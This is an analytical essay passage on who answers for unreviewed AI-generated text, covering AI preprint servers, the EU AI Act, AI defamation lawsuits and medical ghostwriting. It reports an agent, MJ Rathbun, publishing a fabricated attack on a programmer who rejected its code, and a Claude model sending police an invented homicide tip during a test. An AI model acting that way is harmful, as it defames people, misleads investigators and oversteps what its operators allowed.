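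Avasthi (2026) describes arXiv's limit of two submissions a month and three active at a time, with rejected papers counting towards the total. She objects that the availability of volunteers now determines how much science people can share. In her view, research that agents carry out overnight is still human science if people choose the questions and judge the results. This defence doesn't cover papers that nobody has judged, and an author can at least read two papers a month. Her post begins with an unusually clear disclosure that she gave Claude her complaints and ideas, had it organise them into a draft, argued with it, and revised whatever she disagreed with. Readers learn from this what the model did and that she stands behind the result.

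Other servers accept AI authors, among them AgentRxiv, aiXiv and AiraXiv. *An AI-Driven Open-Access Platform for Human and AI Scientists* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes AiraXiv, where an agent can submit a paper, read the comments and post a new version through a direct software connection. AI reviewers score each paper, but authors can treat the scores as advice. A paper therefore only has to pass automated screening for harmful material, and can become public without a person having read it.

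AiraXiv also handled submissions for a 2025 conference on AI scientists, where human experts made the final decisions. They accepted 26 of the 82 AI-generated papers (31.7%) and half of the 32 written by humans. The conference had a separate track for AI work, so at least readers who find a paper through the conference avoid the confusion that Rachel So's name caused.

About a fifth of submissions were revised at least once during the conference, and the new versions generally scored higher with the AI reviewers. So an agent on such a server can correct its paper in response to criticism. Pan and colleagues list governance and the ability to audit the system among the problems they still have to solve. If an operator switches off an agent after it posts a paper, the paper can stay online with nobody to reply to comments.

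## The view that the publishing or developing organisation should answer

An operator can switch off an agent and disappear, leaving its posts online. The organisations that helped publish them are usually much easier to find. They include the website's owner (perhaps a newspaper or research centre), the company that hosts the site, and the developer that trained the model. Any of them could in principle be the author of record for text that no person has read.

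### What an organisation can do that an operator cannot

MJ Rathbun's operator never gave a name. Even if Shambaugh had known who it was, the operator might have had no money to pay damages. A company usually has money, and a court can still reach it after the employee who set up the agent has left. A company also has a reputation to lose, so it has more reason than an anonymous hobbyist to be careful.

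A developer can also correct more than one agent at a time. The agent MJ Rathbun made roughly this point in a GitHub comment that Shambaugh quotes, asking what an operator could do to it "beyond adding a system prompt note", meaning an extra line in its standing instructions. Shambaugh found the comment confused, and the agent ignored that its operator could switch it off. But a developer can retrain the model, which an operator usually can't, and the change then reaches everyone who uses the new version.

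This argument is stronger for some organisations than for others. A publisher decides what appears under its name. A hosting platform can delete a page, but it usually has no part in writing it. A developer shapes a model without knowing what most users will publish with it.

### Publishers and Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It covers AI-generated or AI-altered text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Whoever uses the AI system must disclose that the text is artificial, unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

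The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it reads these terms, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission reads "public interest" broadly, to include politics, public health, consumer safety and scientific developments that people may want to debate, but not fantasy novels or most advertising.

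The Act places the duty on the "deployer", which is much the same as the operator defined earlier. When employees run an AI system on a company's instructions, the deployer is the company, not the employees, so the company can't escape this duty by naming a junior employee as the person in charge of its agent.

For human review, the Commission requires someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance of the text deliberately and, at a minimum, check the facts. Editorial control requires an editor who can approve, change or reject the text for reasons of substance, and who actually does so. A spelling check isn't enough, nor is a review by another AI system or a quick approval by an editor who hasn't engaged with the content. If an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies.

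A standing approval clearly fails this test. The Commission states that "the mere existence of an editorial policy" does not count as review, and a standing approval is little more than that. The Commission's examples include a website that posts AI-generated articles on EU policy without deliberate review, and a storm warning that a weather institute generates with AI and posts on social media. The institute may have good reason to trust its system, but it has to label the warning unless somebody reviews it and the institute takes editorial responsibility.

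Article 50(4) thus requires a label on unreviewed text but does not prohibit publishing it. The exception for reviewed text requires someone to hold editorial responsibility, which means "ultimate legal responsibility" for the publication. The Commission wants readers to be able to find the name and contact details of whoever holds it. A publisher that reads its AI-generated articles and omits the label should therefore tell readers whom to contact, while one that reads nothing can comply with Article 50(4) by adding the label. Other laws may require a website to identify its owner, but the label itself does not tell readers where to send a complaint.

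Article 50(1) of the Act might have been more useful to Shambaugh. It requires companies that provide AI systems to design them to inform people that they are dealing with AI. The Commission interprets this to mean that an agent must also disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting", and its examples of systems covered include coding agents and bots on social networks. An agent that followed this guidance would have named its operator when it first commented on the matplotlib page. However, the rule applies to direct interaction, so it may not cover a blog post that readers can't reply to.

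MJ Rathbun published its attack almost six months before these rules took effect, and Article 50(4) might not have applied even if they had been in force. The Act exempts individuals who use AI for "purely personal, non-professional activity". One of the Commission's examples is someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and shares them on social media. A hobbyist who ran a bug-fixing agent as a "social experiment" would probably be exempt too. Article 50(4) is therefore most useful against organisations that people could already find.

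### A publisher that retracted its article

Ars Technica's mistake in reporting the Rathbun case shows what readers gain from a publisher they can identify. On February 13, 2026, the technology news site published an article that attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. Two days later the site replaced the article with an *Editor's Note* (2026), in which editor-in-chief Ken Fisher called the quotations "a serious failure of our standards" and reported that a review of recent work had found no further problems. The reporter apologised and took responsibility. The site later dismissed him, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

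Shambaugh considers this an example of accountability working. The more than 1,300 people who commented on the site's statement knew which organisation to be angry with and what it had done wrong. He contrasts this with the agent, which he calls "untraceable" and "unaccountable". Fisher's note appeared within two days, whereas the agent's attack stayed online even after the agent apologised.

Ars Technica retracted the article promptly, but removing the whole text left the record less clear than it should have been. Shambaugh worried that readers would think the story about the agent was false, and he reports that some already had. He asked the site to restore the text and explain specifically what had been wrong with it.

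Ars Technica also had a written policy requiring clear labels on AI-generated material, but the quotations got through anyway. Somebody could have caught them by checking Shambaugh's blog or asking him. The publisher's name on the article gave readers a way to get a correction, but it didn't make anyone check the quotations before publication. The site also depends on readers who expect accurate reporting, whereas a company that fills an obscure website with AI-generated articles has much less to lose by ignoring complaints.

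News organisations had to decide how to sign automated text before ChatGPT, when they began using software to turn company earnings and sports results into short reports. Tal Montal and Zvi Reich studied the bylines of such stories in 2017 and found that people's ideas of who the author was often didn't match the credit the organisation printed. But that software mostly filled in templates. An editor who approved a template could put the organisation's name on the results with some confidence, because they knew roughly what every story would say, which an editor can't know when an agent chooses its own subjects.

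### Hosting platforms

A host such as GitHub can delete a page whether or not it can find the operator, so it is the most practical organisation to contact when a text is doing harm. But a host knows much less about how the text was written. GitHub had a record of what the agent did on its site, but not the operator's messages or the agent's personality file, so it could not have explained why the agent called Shambaugh insecure.

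Under the AI Act, a company that only distributes other people's AI-generated content is not a deployer. The European Commission "strongly" encourages such companies to preserve the labels that deployers add, but Article 50 doesn't oblige them to. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, sets out what hosts must do about illegal content.

Moltbook is harder to classify. It displays posts by other people's agents, as an ordinary host does, but it also supplies the instruction file that those agents follow. Through that file, Moltbook tells them when and how to post, so it has some influence over what they write. It would be reasonable to expect more from Moltbook than from a company that rents out storage, though operators still decide whether to connect their agents to it.

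Shambaugh wants laws that would make operators liable for their agents, let people trace an agent to its owner, and require platforms to enforce these rules. The operator would then be answerable for the text, and the platform would be responsible for knowing who the operator is.

### Defamation law when nobody has read the text

Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation. It treats anyone who communicates such a statement to at least one other person as a "publisher", so a hobbyist with a blog can be one, just as a newspaper can. Repeating someone else's false statement can also count as publishing.

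Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, US courts generally do not treat a website as the publisher of material that somebody else provided. This would probably protect GitHub if Shambaugh sued it over the attack. It is less likely to protect a company whose own model writes the false statement, because nobody else has clearly provided it. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?*, law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discuss why Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Baughman's *Defamation by chatbot* takes the same view and notes that lawsuits over generative AI are now testing it.

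American plaintiffs usually also have to prove fault. A private individual generally has to show at least carelessness, while a public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. A person who hasn't read a statement can't easily have known that it was false, so an operator or company could improve its legal position against public figures by reviewing less of what its agent publishes.

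There are two plausible ways around this. A court could find it careless to let an agent publish claims about real people without review, which would help private individuals. It could also consider what the publisher did after someone complained, since the publisher could no longer say it didn't know. MJ Rathbun's operator learned of the angry reaction and left the post up. Even so, Shambaugh might have trouble suing over much of the post, because American law protects opinions and a court could well treat "insecurity, plain and simple" as an opinion about his motives. He would have a better case over the invented details.

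One early case went in favour of the developer. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, ChatGPT generated a false claim for a journalist in 2023 that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim and partly because Walters hadn't shown that the company was at fault. The attack on Shambaugh was a blog post rather than an answer to one sceptical journalist, and it seems to have persuaded some of its readers.

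More recent plaintiffs have got further. In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, allowed the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google to proceed. He alleges that its chatbot Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault against him (Claims Journal, 2026). Adams called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law". Her decision only lets the case continue, and Volokh and Bambauer note that Delaware makes it unusually easy to get past this stage.

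Google also faces a claim from Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota. AI Overview, the AI summary at the top of Google's search results, contained the false statement that the state's attorney general had sued Wolf River for deceptive practices. Customers cancelled contracts, and Wolf River wants more than $100 million, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

A court in Munich has gone further and held Google liable for an AI Overview that linked companies to an alleged fraud scheme. PPC Land reports that a search on February 10, 2026, produced much the same text after the companies had sent Google a formal legal warning. The court found that the summary did more than display links, because it combined material from several sources into a structure that none of them had. It also rejected Google's argument that users could check the linked pages themselves.

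As ASIS International describes the decision, the court reasoned that only Google could correct the system, and that a notice advising users to verify the answers did not remove Google's liability. The court issued a temporary injunction ordering Google to stop spreading the false claims, and Google planned to appeal. If other courts agree, labelling a text as AI-generated won't be enough to avoid liability for it. A publisher in the EU could then comply with Article 50(4) and still lose a defamation case over the same text.

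These rulings are hard to apply to MJ Rathbun. Google trains the models behind its chatbot and AI Overview, runs both services and shows their answers on its own pages, so it is developer, operator and publisher. In the Rathbun case, different parties held these roles. The Munich court asked who could correct the text, and by that test the model's developer is a poor candidate because it had no access to the blog. The operator had access, and GitHub could at least have taken the page down.

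### A developer whose model sent police a false tip

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a real unsolved killing. Anthropic had given the model the job of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", and it filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect information about such cases. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect.

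Claude submitted the false tip to the police, and the public could not read it, so it was not a publication. The tip also did little damage. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press account in Fortune, reports that the police found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. But the model had invented a witness in a murder case, and no person had read the message before it was sent.

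Anthropic's instructions barred the model from buying anything, opening or logging in to accounts, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions. The company acknowledged that they "did not rule out form submissions". The instruction to "blog frequently" had much the same weakness. In both cases, someone gave an agent advance permission for a range of actions without thinking of the one that caused trouble.

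Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on October 7, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports. The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell them. In their statement in Fortune, the police also reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and investigators.

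Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) lists the tip among several kinds of unintended behaviour, which the company judged to have had "minimal real-world impact". Anthropic notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and began changing how it trains its models.

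This is a much fuller response than Shambaugh got. Anthropic's logs allowed it to find the message, identify the model and explain what it had asked the model to do. The police could criticise a company by name. Keeping logs was not enough, though, because nobody at Anthropic found the message in them for ten weeks. If a detective had followed up the tip in July, an explanation in October would have come too late to prevent the wasted work.

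Anthropic could answer so fully partly because it was running the test. It had written the instructions and held the records, so it was the operator as well as the developer. Its response is weak evidence of how well a developer could answer for text that a customer's agent had published. In that case, the developer may not know what the customer asked for, or that the agent has published anything.

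### No single company saw all of MJ Rathbun's work

MJ Rathbun's operator switched between model providers, so one company's model might have read about the rejected code while another's wrote the attack. GitHub saw only what the agent did on its site, and OpenClaw's developers had only supplied the software. Of those involved, only the operator could have connected all of this activity.

Even a developer that saw only part of what happened could have trained its model to refuse a request to search for damaging facts about a named programmer and write a post attacking him. This makes the developer answerable for how its model behaves, which is a different duty from answering for whether a post is true. Shambaugh thinks such self-regulation by the big companies is important, but points out that it doesn't help with freely available models running on people's own computers. The developers of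 those models can't see what operators do with them, and can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

If a developer had to answer for every text its models wrote, it would have to monitor its customers' work much more closely. A newspaper that asked a model to help investigate a politician might reasonably object. Operators could also avoid the monitoring by switching to a model they run themselves, as some already do. A developer is a better author of record for text it publishes itself, or for text from agents it operates, because it has the instructions and can correct the result.

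Medical journals have long published papers under an organisation's name. For large studies, ICMJE lets a research group put its name in the byline, with or without the names of its members. The corresponding author must then identify the members who can take credit and responsibility as authors. Each of them must meet the usual four criteria and complete a disclosure form.

The European Commission is less strict about names and accepts the contact details of an organisation or a "function", such as the editor's office, as long as someone there has editorial responsibility. These details are probably enough for a reader who wants a correction, and they still work after the editor leaves. But ICMJE's rule makes it harder for everyone in the organisation to assume that somebody else has read the paper. A company that published an agent's work without anyone reading it could put its own name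 in the byline, but it would have no individual authors to list.

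## Whether a named author checks the text, on the evidence of medical ghostwriting

An operator, an editor or a company could put a name on an agent's posts without reading them. The name would give readers someone to contact. Many people also expect the named person to read the posts before publication, since that person will take the blame for them. People disagree about who should answer for unreviewed text largely because they disagree about whether named people will do this. If they do, making operators guarantors would lead many of them to read their agents' posts. Otherwise, a guarantor is useful mainly after a post has done damage, and the journals have good reason to insist that someone read the text.

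Medical ghostwriting is the best-documented test of whether a named author checks the text. Drug companies hired writers to draft articles for medical journals and then found doctors to sign them. The doctors had reputations to protect, and their colleagues would treat patients based on the articles, so they had about as much reason to check the text as anyone could have.

### How DesignWrite produced articles for Wyeth

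The drug company Wyeth sold Prempro, a combination of the hormones estrogen and progestin, to women after menopause. A trial reported in 1998 showed no benefit for women who already had heart disease. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large trial in healthy women, showed that hormone therapy increased the risk of breast cancer and stroke. More than 14,000 people later sued Wyeth over breast cancer. In July 2009, after *PLoS Medicine* and *The New York Times* intervened in the case, a federal judge made about 1,500 internal documents public.

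Fugh-Berman (2010), in *The Haunting of Medical Journals*, used documents from litigation to reconstruct how Wyeth got its articles written. She had been a paid expert witness in that litigation, and documents that lawyers gather to win a case are not a random sample of a company's work. But she quotes at length from the companies' own plans and emails, which are very specific.

Wyeth worked most closely with DesignWrite, a firm that produces articles and conference material for drug companies. In a 1997 plan, DesignWrite offered to help Wyeth decide which data to present, recruit authors and choose journals. Wyeth's marketing department held monthly meetings about the articles, and in 2002 its managers asked for at least one positive study a month. Review articles were especially useful to Wyeth because American law forbids companies from promoting drugs for unapproved uses, but the regulator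 did not treat journal articles as promotion.

A DesignWrite employee wrote the first draft and sent it to Wyeth. The writer worked Wyeth's comments into a second draft before DesignWrite sent it to the academic who would be the named author. The academic's comments, if there were any, went into a third draft. DesignWrite helped submit the article and drafted replies to the journal's reviewers. When one reviewer wanted to change a statement that nobody had shown that hormone therapy causes breast cancer, the ghostwriter answered that the suggestion was "not justified".

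DesignWrite charged $20,000 for each of the 20 reviews that Wyeth assigned to it in 1997, and later charged $25,000 per review. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that the academics received money for signing.

Some manuscripts were ready before they had a named author. In *Ghostwriting* (2009), the editors of *PLoS Medicine* quote a November 2003 email in which a DesignWrite writer thanked colleagues for approving a set of manuscripts, then complained of having "received no word on authors" for one of them, about bone. DesignWrite also moved academics from one article to another. The editors add that ghost authors will not have written every paper in the archive.

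### What the people who signed changed

DesignWrite invited Sandra Leiblum to co-sign a review on menopause and sexuality. Karen Mittleman, who supervised DesignWrite's writers, told her that "we become your postdocs" and promised her complete editorial control. Leiblum was puzzled and asked whether she would be more of an editor than the main writer.

Leiblum found "many factual errors" in the outline, and thought it exaggerated the role of hormones in sexuality and neglected relationships. She agreed to be an author only after DesignWrite had made her numerous changes. People hope a named author will check a text in this way. But the published article still linked "continual estrogen loss" to lower self-esteem and a poorer self-image, which Fugh-Berman counts among Wyeth's marketing messages. Leiblum may have agreed with that sentence, but she was correcting an article whose subject and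 purpose other people had already chosen.

Other academics simply signed, and the documents don't show how many did. Those who wanted changes could usually get them if the marketing message stayed in. One asked to shorten a paper on bone loss and rewrite it for practising doctors. Those at a planning meeting agreed, if the paper still called hormone therapy "the most cost-effective therapy" for preventing bone loss. Another academic tried to credit the ghostwriter as a co-author and failed. A third sent a manuscript to a journal without consulting DesignWrite, which responded with an updated draft containing revisions for him to incorporate.

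Corrections could also be lost when an article was reused. In 1999 Gerald Burr of Wyeth explained to colleagues how to reuse articles that the company had already commissioned. He told them to give the new signatories Mittleman's version from "before the author modified it", because Wyeth owned that draft but not the published article. A new signatory would therefore receive any mistakes the first academic had removed, and would have to notice them independently.

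A company could replace a named author who objected too much. Langdon-Neuner (2008), in *Medical Ghost-Writing*, reports that a company sent the psychiatrist David Healy a finished review and asked him to sign it. He thought it exaggerated the drug's benefits and sent back his own version. The company preferred its original, which contained commercial points that Healy had left out, and that original later appeared in a journal under another scientist's name. McHenry (2010), in *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, cites a former medical writer's account that doctors who were not "particularly malleable" got no further projects.

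So people who raised few objections signed a disproportionate share of the published articles. Academics may have checked drafts more often than the articles suggest, but their checking did little good when a company could keep looking until someone signed.

### What doctors read as a result

At a planning meeting in 2000, someone suggested a researcher as the author of a paper questioning whether progestins contribute to breast cancer. DesignWrite's writer received a list of points to include. The paper appeared in May 2003, after the Women's Health Initiative trial had reported results, and still described the evidence on breast cancer as inconsistent. Another article, from 2002, suggested that women start hormone therapy as early as possible after menopause to prevent Alzheimer's disease. Later analyses of the trial showed that the treatment increased the risk of dementia.

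The most elaborate product was a 2001 journal supplement on breast health. Wyeth held a meeting, chose the speakers' topics and supplied their reading, and DesignWrite drafted the articles from the speakers' slides. One article stated that if hormone therapy increased the risk of breast cancer at all, "this risk must be small". Wyeth spent $413,140.60 on the meeting, the supplement and its accreditation as medical training, and 128,000 physicians received a copy. The supplement acknowledged a grant from Wyeth and attributed its opinions to the named authors, but did not mention DesignWrite.

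Fugh-Berman thinks such articles "almost certainly contributed" to millions of women using hormones they had no medical need for. That is plausible, though nobody can separate the articles' effect from that of decades of other marketing.

### Rofecoxib and the missing deaths

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx from 1999 until September 2004, when it withdrew the drug because of an increased risk of heart disease. In 2008, Joseph Ross and colleagues studied court documents about the drug and found that Merck's staff or hired writers had prepared manuscripts and then recruited academics, who were often listed first or second in the byline. Bartz, in *JAMA article on ghostwriting medical studies*, points to a document that has "External author?" in place of a name.

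Jeffrey Lisse was first author of a report on Merck's Advantage trial that left out the deaths of some participants. He later explained that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial, written the first version of the paper and sent it to him for editing. McHenry quotes his answer to a question about one woman's death: "Basically, I went with the cardiovascular data that was presented to me." Lisse worked on the draft, but even a careful reader can't find an omitted death without the trial's records.

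Ross and colleagues may have wrongly implicated some people. A critic writing in The Rheumatologist, an American medical society's magazine, searched the same database and confirmed several examples of ghostwriting. But the only document the critic found on one researcher was a grant application that someone else had sent to a different drug company, and it merely cited the researcher's article. Evidence that a company ran a ghostwriting programme does not show what each named author did.

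### Study 329

SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline, tested the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) on adolescents in a trial called Study 329. McHenry, who has consulted for a law firm, reports that a writer at a communications company produced every draft of the article from a summary of SmithKline Beecham's final report. The 22 named authors had limited input. The article appeared in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry* in 2001. It presented paroxetine as safe and effective for ages 12 to 18 and credited the writer with "editorial assistance". The authors deny that it was ghostwritten.

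In 2002 a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration judged the paroxetine study "a failed trial", because neither of the drugs tested had done significantly better than a placebo. That year, doctors in the United States wrote more than two million prescriptions of paroxetine for children and adolescents, according to Retraction Watch's *Re-analysis of controversial Paxil study shows drug ineffective and unsafe for teens* (2015). The manufacturer's marketing had described the trial as showing "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety".

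Joanna Le Noury and colleagues published a new analysis of the trial's data in 2015. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that depression scores fell by an average of 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on the placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. For 34% of the 275 participants, Le Noury's team also had the original case report forms, on which doctors had recorded what happened to each patient. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data*, these forms let them reclassify events that the first analysis had counted as mood changes, some of them as suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

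According to *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?* in Psychiatric News, Martin Keller, the first author of the 2001 article, and his colleagues replied that anyone could do better by reanalysing the data with refined methods. That is a fair defence of how they classified particular events, but it does not explain why they called the drug effective.

The journal took no public action until September 30, 2025, three weeks after a lawyer, George Murgatroyd, sued its owner and its publisher. It then attached an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about an article still under review. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) quotes Peter Doshi, an editor at *The BMJ*, who called the notice "devoid of detail" because it did not describe the concerns. By then other publications had cited the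 article 451 times. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports that the journal had still not finished its review when a judge dismissed the lawsuit on March 24, 2026. The judge ruled that a journal article was not a consumer product under the law Murgatroyd had used.

The article has listed all 22 names throughout, so critics have had people to write to, but in 25 years it has not been corrected.

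### How common ghost and guest authors are

Court documents cover only companies that were sued. To find out how common the practice was, Annette Flanagin and colleagues surveyed corresponding authors about articles published in six medical journals in 1996. Of the 809 articles for which they received replies, about 19% had an honorary author and about 11% had a ghost author. Joseph Wislar and colleagues repeated the survey for 630 articles published in six leading journals in 2008. About 70% of the authors contacted replied to each survey.

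*Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts* (Bosch, Esfandiari and McHenry, 2012) reports that the share of articles with honorary or ghost authorship fell from 29.1% to 21.0% between two surveys. Ghost authorship declined, while honorary authorship stayed much the same. The surveys did not cover an identical set of journals, so the comparison is approximate.

Both surveys asked people to report their own misconduct or that of their co-authors. The three in ten who did not reply may have had more to hide. Some respondents may not have known there was anything to report, such as a professor who believes that running the department earns a place on the byline. Langdon-Neuner cites a survey at one university in which 50 of 66 researchers had not heard of ICMJE's authorship criteria.

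Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues avoided this problem in 2007 by comparing published reports of industry trials with the plans the companies had filed with an ethics committee. They counted a ghost author if someone who had written the plan, analysed the data or written the article was not named anywhere in the published version. They found at least one in 33 of 44 trials, or 75%. This is far above 11%, partly because they looked only at trials that companies had started and counted unnamed statisticians as well as unnamed writers. But it suggests that self-report misses many ghost authors.

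None of these figures measures how often a named author checked the text. Someone could be a guest author and still read every line, or do the research and never open the final draft. The nearest figure comes from a study of Cochrane reviews, which summarise the evidence on medical treatments. Langdon-Neuner reports that one in five review authors had taken no part in drafting or revising the text.

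### Listing contributions and naming the writer

The contribution lists that journals began to print in the late 1990s may have helped to reduce ghost authorship, although nobody has shown that they did. They are weak because the information comes from the people who would have to admit to using a ghostwriter. The editors of *PLoS Medicine* concluded in 2009 that companies were getting round these rules.

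Matheson (2016), in *The ICMJE Recommendations and pharmaceutical marketing*, distinguishes documenting a company's role from communicating it. A journal can record in small print that a company designed a trial, owned its data and paid the writer, while the byline leads readers to credit a professor. He wants the company's name in the title or the byline. The disclosure in Rachel So's papers had the same weakness.

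Naming the medical writer helps if the wording is honest. The Study 329 article thanked its writer for "editorial assistance", which did not reveal that the writer had produced every draft. A 2006 review of a device for treating depression thanked a writer for "editorial support" on early drafts without disclosing that the device's manufacturer was paying her. Langdon-Neuner asked ICMJE to require articles to name whoever wrote the first draft, whoever paid for the help and everyone who approved the final text. ICMJE's October 2007 revision included none of this. The journal *Neurology* went further and required writers to be listed as authors.

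Some journals also require signed permission from anyone named in the acknowledgments. A writer may refuse because the authors have made changes that the writer thinks are wrong or dishonest, and the article would then omit the name of the one person who had objected to the changes.

Even with full disclosure of who wrote an article, readers don't know whether the professor named as its author checked the company writer's draft.

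### Access to data, and checks by outsiders

Lisse's case is a strong argument for giving authors the data. Matheson found that ICMJE required only that authors be able to see the data if they asked. He also found that many academics saw only a summary prepared by the company. ICMJE advised authors not to sign agreements that restricted their access, but Matheson thinks it should have insisted on contracts that guaranteed them the full database.

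Access to the data allows someone to check the text but doesn't ensure that anyone does. An operator could meet the guarantor's condition of access by saving every page an agent reads, and never open the files.

Trial registration has probably done more good. Since 2005, ICMJE's journals have required researchers to enter a trial in a public register by the time the first patient joins. Anyone can then notice if the published article drops the outcome the trial was supposed to measure. Matheson considers registration one of ICMJE's most important protections against commercial bias, though a company can still put a flattering interpretation on results it has reported in full. Unlike a contribution list, a register does not depend on the author's honesty or diligence. Gøtzsche's count of ghost authors and the reanalysis of Study 329 also came from outsiders with access to original records.

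### Whether the people who signed paid for it

Merck agreed to settle the lawsuits over rofecoxib for $4.85 billion, according to a Fierce Pharma news item on the study by Ross and colleagues. GlaxoSmithKline agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion over several matters, including its promotion of paroxetine for adolescents and its role in the Study 329 article. Pfizer paid $430 million in 2004 over the marketing of the epilepsy drug Neurontin, in which ghostwritten articles had played a part.

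The academics who signed had much less to fear. As of 2012, Bosch and colleagues knew of no case in which injured patients had sued a guest author, although some patients had begun to sue the ghostwriting firms. According to Langdon-Neuner, signing also brought academics effortless additions to their CVs, a reputation as leading experts and invitations to speak in exotic places.

Even an author who was caught signing a ghostwritten paper could avoid being publicly named. Fugh-Berman was once invited to sign a manuscript, and a journal later asked her to review the identical text, submitted under another person's name. The journal's editor raised the matter with other medical editors, but nobody published that person's name. In 2009 the editors of *PLoS Medicine* wanted journals to retract such papers, ban the authors and inform their universities.

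Simon Stern and Trudo Lemmens proposed in 2011 that courts treat signing a ghostwritten article as fraud. They suggested using the American racketeering law, among other routes, under which readers might claim that the fraud had made their journal subscriptions less valuable. They accepted that each reader's loss would be tiny, and hoped that the threat to a doctor's reputation would be enough of a deterrent. Bosch and colleagues liked the idea but doubted that any law firm would take on so much work for so little money.

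Bosch and colleagues suggested suing on behalf of injured patients instead. Many American courts follow a principle that people who give out information carelessly can be liable if they should have known that someone's safety depended on it. This fits quite well when a doctor prescribes a drug because of a false article and the patient is then injured. Bosch and colleagues think that relying on the company's summary would not be a defence for the author. They hoped that academics would check the data before signing if they might be questioned about it under oath. One of the three is a lawyer at a firm that had worked on such cases, so he had a professional interest in the answer. Courts had not tested the theory against a guest author.

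Guest authors rarely faced penalties, so the ghostwriting record can't show how people would behave if they could lose their jobs for signing a text they hadn't read. arXiv's one-year bans for unchecked AI output may eventually provide better evidence of how people behave when penalties are serious.

Putting a respected name on a text may even make other people less careful. Langdon-Neuner quotes an anonymous ghostwriter who felt no guilt about the work: "if doctors have their name on it, that's their responsibility, not mine". Lisse, who relied on Merck for the data, also thought that checking was up to someone else.

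### The case for professional writers

Langdon-Neuner, who edited the journal of the European Medical Writers Association, argues that companies mostly hire writers for ordinary reasons. A large trial collects data from clinics in many countries, and few doctors have the time or training to turn it into a readable article. Without help, some results might appear late or not at all. Writers may also know the rules on publication better than the doctors they work for. Under the profession's guidelines, the named authors should decide what an article contains and credit the writer. Under one set, writers are also advised not to prepare the first draft of an opinion piece.

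People have argued for decades about whether an author can let someone else write a paper and still take responsibility for it. In a 1995 exchange in JAMA, which Matheson quotes, DeBakey and DeBakey objected that writing is part of the thinking, because someone who writes up an experiment carefully may discover a flaw in it. Flanagin and Rennie, both editors at the journal, replied that many scientists need help with writing and that journals should require disclosure of that help rather than prohibit it.

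DeBakey and DeBakey's point applies to any approval of finished prose. Someone reading a fluent draft can agree with it without working out how each step follows from the last, which they would have to do if they were drafting the argument themselves. But a good working arrangement can make up for most of this. An author who has the data, gives the writer an outline and can reject the draft will probably catch the serious errors.

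A professional writer who works openly and under supervision is a poor comparison for an agent that publishes unreviewed text, because an informed person reads the writer's drafts.

### How far an agent resembles a ghostwriter

Wyeth's ghostwriters served a hidden client. Doctors who knew that Wyeth had commissioned an article could have guessed which way it leaned. As far as anyone has shown, MJ Rathbun had no client with something to sell. The attack on Shambaugh was unfair, but it wasn't part of a campaign, so readers could not have corrected for its bias by asking who had paid for it.

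Wyeth, the hidden client, also supplied people who read the articles before publication. The named author could see DesignWrite's text before it reached a journal, and so could Wyeth's marketing staff and often its scientists. They were checking whether the article served the company, but one of them might well have noticed an invented patient or a reference to an article that did not exist. No person saw the attack on Shambaugh before it was public. An agent without a client is less likely than a company's ghostwriter to mislead readers on purpose, but more likely to publish an obvious mistake.

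An agent could still have a hidden client. Instead of paying $20,000 for a review article, a company could pay a hobbyist to run an agent that praises its products, and put its marketing messages in the agent's instructions. Readers would need to know who gave the agent its instructions as well as who signed its posts, just as Langdon-Neuner wanted to know who had paid the writer.

The other large difference is that most guest authors saw a draft, whereas an operator who publishes unreviewed text has seen none of it. The guest authors' changes ranged from extensive to none, and one author of a Vioxx article later said he had never seen any revision of it. If doctors with their names and reputations at stake and a draft in hand did not reliably check articles about drug safety, an operator is unlikely to check a blog just because it carries their name. The same weakness appeared more recently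 at Agents4Science, where many human co-authors let through references that may not exist.

An operator does have one advantage over a guest author, which is the power to change a post or hold it back without anyone's permission. Leiblum had to bargain for her corrections, and Healy's had no effect because the company found somebody else to sign. The ghostwriting record is therefore a reason to doubt that a signature will make operators read the text, but an operator who did read it could be a more effective check than most guest authors were.

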